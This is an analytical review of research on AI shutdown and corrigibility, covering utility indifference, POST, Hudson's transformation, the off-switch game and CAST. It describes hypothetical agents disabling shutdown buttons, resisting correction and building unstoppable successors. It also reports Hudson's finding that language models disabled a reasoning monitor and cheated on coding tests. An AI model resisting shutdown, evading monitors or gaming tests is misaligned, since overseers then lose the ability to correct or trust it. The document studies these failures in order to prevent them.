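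So Holtman is right that the 2015 result doesn't rule out the indifference approach. The proof shows that a well-informed agent will behave as intended in worlds where nothing corrupts its reward function.

The correction also doesn't remove other incentives to disable the button. If disabling it would raise car production by 1%, the agent would do so. Holtman recommends ensuring that disabling the button would set back the agent's goal, for example by having the agent stop unless it keeps receiving signed messages from a control centre. Thornley's proposal similarly requires that resisting shutdown set back the agent's goals.

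### Keeping the shutdown mechanism working

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to preserve equipment it needs only for shutdown, to make sure people give it the right instruction, or to avoid building agents that can't be corrected. They include Holtman's work among utility indifference methods.

Holtman's simulations confirm the first of these. In one, the agent will lose its ability to build electric cars at the tenth timestep unless it gives up one car to prevent this. The agent doesn't prevent the loss, because the loss reduces both the utility it can get after the button is pressed and the amount that the correction subtracts, by the same amount.

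Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs to shut down successfully. A further penalty enforces this by subtracting 10,000 points whenever the agent couldn't reach a minimum score under its post-press goal. With the penalty, the agent pays to protect electric production and no longer builds a second petrol car line that can't be stopped.

The penalty doesn't cover every new agent. It wouldn't apply to an unstoppable machine that makes only petrol engines, because the score counts only finished cars. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, since their own plans may change. This is plausible, but it means Holtman's claim to meet the requirement about new agents depends partly on a prediction.

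Carey and Everitt think causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, does better. The agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its control decided whether it received a shutdown instruction. It gains nothing from influencing the instruction, but it has reason to prepare for it and to avoid building agents that would ignore it. But it still has no reason to keep people informed. Such a chatbot wouldn't deceive its user to avoid shutdown, but it might not mention the fact that would make the user want to stop.

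Carey and Everitt's own standard, shutdown instructability, deals with this directly. The agent must obey shutdown requests, ensure that people make them whenever letting it continue would be worse, and never become so indispensable that shutting it down does harm. They prove that people can expect to be no worse off with such an agent. To build one, however, developers would first need a workable approximation of what counts as harm.

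### Acting as if shutdown will never come

Thornley objects that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents act as if they were certain that nobody will ever shut them down, so they make long-term investments that will almost certainly never pay off. In Holtman's simulations, an agent given the chance in the sixth timestep stops production to double the petrol line's output, and people press the button before it can use the improvement. The agent can predict exactly when people will press the button, but it ignores this when deciding what to invest in.

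We can compare the proposals using the earlier choice between Exploit (1 unit now) and Invest (3 units at the next timestep), with a 99% chance that someone will shut the agent down in between.

- An ordinary maximizer compares 1 with 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 and takes the 1 unit.
- An indifferent agent expects full compensation for a shutdown, so it compares 1 with 3 and invests.
- A Neutrality+ agent ignores the true odds and uses the weight that its training gave to each trajectory length. If early shutdown has weight *w*, it compares 1 with 3 × (1 − *w*), and invests whenever *w* is below two thirds.

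With equal weights, Thornley's agent therefore makes the same mistake as the indifferent one. If developers set *w* at 0.8, the agent would take the 1 unit. But it would also take the 1 unit when the chance of shutdown was only 1% and the investment was worth 2.97 units on average, a case in which the indifferent agent correctly invests. Thornley's proposal does better only if developers correctly anticipate how likely early shutdown will be.

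Thornley also points out that Armstrong and Holtman specify a utility function but give no method for training an agent to have it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) instead builds a safety layer around the agent's machine learning system, so that the agent's safety properties hold from the moment someone switches it on. People can repeatedly change the agent's goal through a special terminal, but the layer sometimes only partly suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

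This answers Thornley's objection for agents that plan using an explicit reward function. The objection still applies to language models, because they don't consult such a function when they act and the layer therefore has nothing to modify.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues also showed that the original formula gives an agent an incentive to manage the news. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether its task is worth 12 or 8, with equal chances. If the press is independent of the news, E[*N* | no press] is 10. But suppose the agent arranges in advance for someone to press the button after bad news. The button then goes unpressed only after good news, so E[*N* | no press] rises to 12, and θ gives the agent 12 after a press as well. Its expected utility has risen from 10 to 12, although the task is worth no more than before.

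Holtman's correction avoids this because the agent computes it from the state of the world when the button is pressed, including the bad news. The agent therefore receives 8 instead of 12, and its expected utility stays at 10.

Thornley admits that Neutrality+ shares the original problem. In Thornley's example, an agent learns the result of a coin toss at the first timestep and earns $2 over its first two timesteps either way. After one result, it earns nothing more but is sure to run for a third timestep. After the other, it has an 80% chance of an early shutdown and earns another $3 if it keeps running. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only after the second result, cutting that 80% chance to 20%.

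| Option | Average earnings given early shutdown | Average earnings given later shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | $2 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Build it for free | $2 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Build it for $1 | $1 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The robot makes the lucky result more common among the longer runs, from 1 in 6 to 4 in 9, without raising what the agent earns on either result at a given length. This raises the longer runs' average from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1.

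Thornley expects such costs to deter neutral agents in practice. The agent must also commit itself before the news arrives, because the agent won't pay to resist afterwards. It will probably do so openly, since it will choose the cheapest way, and people can then shut it down. But $1 is half of what the agent earns in its first two timesteps. If the robot cost less than about 42 cents, the agent would still build it, and a software agent might be able to write a conditional script for almost nothing.

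The problem comes from judging a plan by how well things go given a certain kind of shutdown. The off-switch game and Harms's proposal don't judge plans this way, so they don't create this particular incentive.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts changes, including shutdown:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update that people send through an official channel. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing updates.
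2. Reward each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.
4. Make the agent care only about the reward for its current action, and pay that reward as soon as it chooses. It then gains nothing from protecting its goal for the future or tampering with how the reward is calculated.

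In the numerical example, suppose the agent can now refuse shutdown without losing any utility. Leaving the button alone would be worth 10 and tampering 9. The agent receives 10 for leaving the button alone and refusing shutdown, 9 + δ for tampering and accepting, and 10 + δ for leaving the button alone and accepting, so it does best by carrying on with its task and shutting down if told to.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to prevent updates, and that the agent loses no performance as long as nobody requests one. The proof covers goals that place no value on the agent's own goal as such, and assumes that the world responds the same way whatever goal the agent has. An extended version penalizes the agent for creating other agents that can't be corrected, but developers must already know which actions would create them.

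In a maze with official and unofficial shutdown signals, agents with the transformed goal usually blocked only the unofficial ones, as intended. Agents with ordinary training almost never did this, even when Hudson added rewards for updates or forced them to accept official ones.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so in 73% of cases, but the rate fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so the new goal made them willing to accept shutdown without making them more honest about the task. Hudson changed only the prompt, and whether training would produce the same behaviour is still an open question.

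Hudson objects that Holtman's 2020 design has trouble with agents that know they are part of the world. Holtman's 2019 design, which places the reward function inside the world, has less trouble with this. Hudson's method has a stronger advantage in training. Holtman's agent needs a model of the world good enough to work out how two hypothetical agents would fare. In Hudson's method, part of the neural network can learn to predict the value each action would have if the agent refused updates, although this requires some updates to fail to take effect during training.

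However, the transformation doesn't solve the investment problem. Because the reward assumes that the agent refuses updates, an agent choosing between 1 unit now and 3 units later will invest for the 3 units, even when it has a 99% chance of being told to shut down before they arrive. It will still shut down if told to.

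## Giving the agent a reason to defer: the off-switch game and corrigibility as the only goal

Neutral and indifferent agents leave the shutdown button alone because they gain nothing from influencing it. The off-switch game describes a robot that expects to do better if the button works. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start with a robot that aims to give a human what she wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

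- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action if it is good and presses the off switch if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might do harm.

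This works only because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the switch instead stopped the robot at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Real people fall somewhere in between. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*

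Deferring beats acting here only if *e*, the probability that the human errs, is below 0.3. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, deferring beats acting by 10 × (1 − *p* − *e*). The robot therefore defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess. At *p* = 0.99, it defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and deferring to a fallible one lowers its expected payoff.

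Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that overriding people is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also study a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and who allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)). With β = 10, this person makes the wrong choice 27% of the time when 10 units are at stake, but less than 1% of the time when 50 are. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

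Δ = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure of the action's value and the human is good at telling good actions from bad ones.

The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if designers add more uncertainty to encourage deference, the robot becomes less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

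### When deferring stops paying

The argument assumes that the robot already aims at what the human wants. Suppose training has instead produced a robot that wants paperclips, and the action would make 4 of them. If the human allows the action 70% of the time, deferring yields 2.8 paperclips on average and acting yields 4. The robot can learn about the human's wishes from her decision, but it doesn't care about them.

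Even a well-meaning robot may stop deferring once it has learned enough. In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. This does little harm if the robot has learned correctly, but the robot has the least reason to defer when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

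Even a very small chance of human error can remove an agent's reason to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But she might misspeak or be wrong about what she wants, and if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

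Rob would still like to hear Alice's answer, because free information can't make his decision worse on average, but he wouldn't necessarily follow it. With a 2% error rate, a "no" from Alice leaves about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Rob expects a gain of 45 if she would and a loss of 5 if she wouldn't, so he books anyway. Neth concludes that designers have to worry about the robot's initial beliefs, which may be as hard to get right as its goal. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since its appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify what people want.

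Neth also questions whether advanced agents will always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly can also have good reason to turn down free information, and no realistic computer can update perfectly.

Deferring can be a mistake even when the human is perfectly rational, because the robot may know things she doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

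| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

Letting the assistant say which code it has would solve the problem, because the human could then make the right choice every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational human. But they also show that giving the human more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the assistant defer less. An advanced system may know far more than it could explain to anyone, so it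 may not be able to pass on everything it has observed.

Thorstad defends the basic idea by considering what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. Suppose the human in the first example errs 10% of the time and asks the robot to shut down. The chance that the action is good falls from 70% to 21%, and its expected value falls from 4 to −5.9, so the robot would stop even if it could ignore her.

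A request gives the agent even more reason to defer when the agent might do something terrible. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −500. Its expected value is 4.9 before the request and −32.5 afterwards, even though the human is still wrong 10% of the time. Rob ignores Alice because the worst he can do is book a hotel she mildly dislikes. The two arguments are compatible, and Thorstad's is strongest in the cases where shutdown matters most.

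It still requires an agent that thinks a catastrophe is possible and would mind causing one. Thorstad replies that critics need to give reasons for expecting agents so indifferent to people. A dog doesn't always do what its owner wants, but it won't eat its owner. That is a reasonable challenge to predictions of disaster, but a designer who wants protection against badly trained agents can't assume those agents will care about people.

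Other researchers have changed the agent's goal so that deference depends less on its beliefs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five utilities, with deference first and the ordinary task last, and proves that in a single round the agent always waits for the human, whatever each side knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models the human in the game as having incomplete preferences, and gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task.

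### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms thinks that uncertainty is the wrong foundation for deference. If Alice gives Bob an order and he obeys only when he judges that obeying would be good, he isn't treating it as an order. Harms makes this point about a related proposal by Alex Turner, but it applies equally to the off-switch robot. Harms also calls utility indifference a dead end for corrigibility. He thinks corrigibility concerns the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person or group whose correction it should accept. The utility functions that Soares and colleagues studied describe only the world outside that relationship.

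In *0. CAST* (short for Corrigibility as Singular Target), Harms (2024) therefore proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Harms argues that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down or changed all stem from one fairly simple property. A corrigible agent sees itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to help its principal find and fix the flaws. When asked for coffee, it checks what kind the principal wants and whether fetching it would cause any trouble, then fetches it in a way that is easy for the principal to follow and stop. It also reports its own faults without being asked.

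The agent can still do other work when the principal tells it to. Harms objects to training it to value that work for its own sake. Suppose developers train an agent to care equally about corrigibility and ethics. Training will probably give it only a rough version of ethics. When the developers try to correct this, the agent has a reason to resist or deceive them, since the corrected agent would do less of what it now considers right. An agent that cares only about corrigibility has no such reason.

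Harms also doubts that corrigibility will emerge from other goals. Paul Christiano has suggested that an AI serving people's short-term preferences would accept correction because people would want it to. Harms replies that the AI might misunderstand those preferences, for instance by giving happiness too much weight. It might then not admit the mistake, because doing so would lead to less happiness.

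An agent whose only goal is corrigibility has no ethics of its own. If its principal asked for a bioweapon, it would build one after repeatedly checking that the principal understood the consequences. It could still refuse such requests from ordinary users if its principal had told it to. Harms regards misuse as probably the greatest flaw of the approach, and suggests that the principal be a small group of people whom governments have chosen for their wisdom. This demands a lot of institutions. Thornley's proposal doesn't rely on it in the same way, because POST is compatible with also training the agent to have ethical preferences.

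### The formal measure and its failure

Harms also tried to express corrigibility as a formula. The idea was that a corrigible agent gives its principal power, and that people have power if things go better by a given standard when they act on that standard than when they act on some other one. Let *v* and *v*′ be two random draws from a fixed range of possible values. In simplified form, the measure is

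power = E[*v*(outcome if the principal acts on *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome if the principal acts on *v*′)]

In both terms, the principal's real values are *v*′. Harms hoped this would make the agent respond to what the principal does, rather than act on a guess about what the principal wants.

In November 2025, Harms reported that the formula rewards an agent for ruining the world. To see why, suppose a principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the agent can tell which. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and poison −10.

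| Agent's policy | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve whatever the principal asks for | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serve poison if the request matches the principal's real wish, and the requested drink otherwise | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The second agent scores higher because poisoning people lowers the term the formula subtracts. Since people usually ask for what they want, it would poison almost everyone.

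Dropping the second term fixes this example, but Harms worries that if the principal's instructions were unclear, the agent would pursue whatever most possible values favour, which might mean gathering power. Harms discarded the formula. The training plan doesn't use it and so is unaffected, but without it developers have no mathematical test of whether an agent is corrigible.

### Would a near miss correct itself?

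Harms's plan starts with a model trained on examples of corrigible behaviour. Researchers then put it in unfamiliar situations in a closed laboratory, look for failures, and add them to the training data. They make the model more capable only gradually, and stop whenever it behaves incorrigibly.

The plan doesn't require perfect training. An agent that wants paperclips will protect that goal, even if its designers meant it to want something slightly different. But an agent that is nearly corrigible will let its principal change it in most situations, and may help find what is wrong. Small errors then shrink with each correction, which Harms compared to a marble rolling into a basin.

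Harms acknowledged from the beginning that learning to be competent may also push an agent away from corrigibility. Such an agent learns to protect itself from interference, and it could come to resist its principal's interference too. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason. Harms didn't know whether this pressure would outweigh the one toward corrigibility.

The researcher Jeremy Gillen later persuaded Harms that the basin image was misleading. Two agents may behave almost equally corrigibly but work very differently inside. Turning one into the other might require a new architecture and an almost entirely new mind, rather than a series of small adjustments. Such a large change could easily make the agent less corrigible.

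Gillen also convinced Harms that developers would soon run out of useful feedback. They might train away every visible sign of incorrigibility and leave the cause in place, as an engineer might stop an engine's grinding noise without fixing the fault. The engineer will discover the mistake when someone drives the car, but developers of a very powerful AI can't safely learn this way. Harms now thinks iteration could succeed only with a much better theory of how minds work.

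These objections leave little reason to expect a near miss to correct itself. Even so, an agent that accepts correction is easier to repair than one that resists, but its developers have to know that something is wrong and how to fix it. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values, because it is simpler and a near miss is less likely to be disastrous.

Experiments could show how far current training methods get toward corrigibility. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it.

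### Shutdown alone or the whole of corrigibility

CAST is meant to cover all the corrigible behaviour on Soares and colleagues' list, while POST is meant to cover only shutdown. Thornley describes the wider project as using simple, formal conditions from decision theory to design and train agents. POST should be simpler to train than corrigibility because it is a condition only on trajectory length. Thornley intends it only as a third line of defence.

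Harms replies that general obedience is also much simpler than human values, so training for it could succeed even if training for full alignment fails. This is reasonable, but Thornley still has the stronger case on training, because DReST gives developers a reward function and a score for neutrality, while CAST depends on examples of good behaviour and on people's ability to recognize it.

The narrower aim causes more trouble when an agent builds other agents. Harms imagines a neutral agent that wants paperclips and is about to write a successor. Writing another neutral agent would take 99,000 keystrokes, and writing an ordinary paperclip maximizer would take 55,000. The agent chooses the maximizer because it is less work and will make more paperclips quickly, and by the time anyone notices, shutting down the original achieves nothing. Neutrality requires this choice if the maximizer yields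 more paperclips however long the original agent runs.

Thornley again relies on people stepping in, since a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is doing. Their intervention helps only if they are watching closely enough. As Harms understands the proposal, developers could also tell the agent to build only successors that accept shutdown, and it would have no reason to disobey in order to survive longer. Harms objects that developers would have to train the agent to follow this instruction reliably, which carries the same risks that POST was supposed to avoid. Harms argues that it would be easier to train the agent to be corrigible in general, since such an agent would build corrigible successors anyway.

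Harms is right that POST doesn't solve the successor problem by itself. CAST would solve it if training produced a truly corrigible agent, but an agent that fell slightly short could pass its flaws on to every agent it builds. Developers using either approach would therefore need to restrict and inspect what their agents create.
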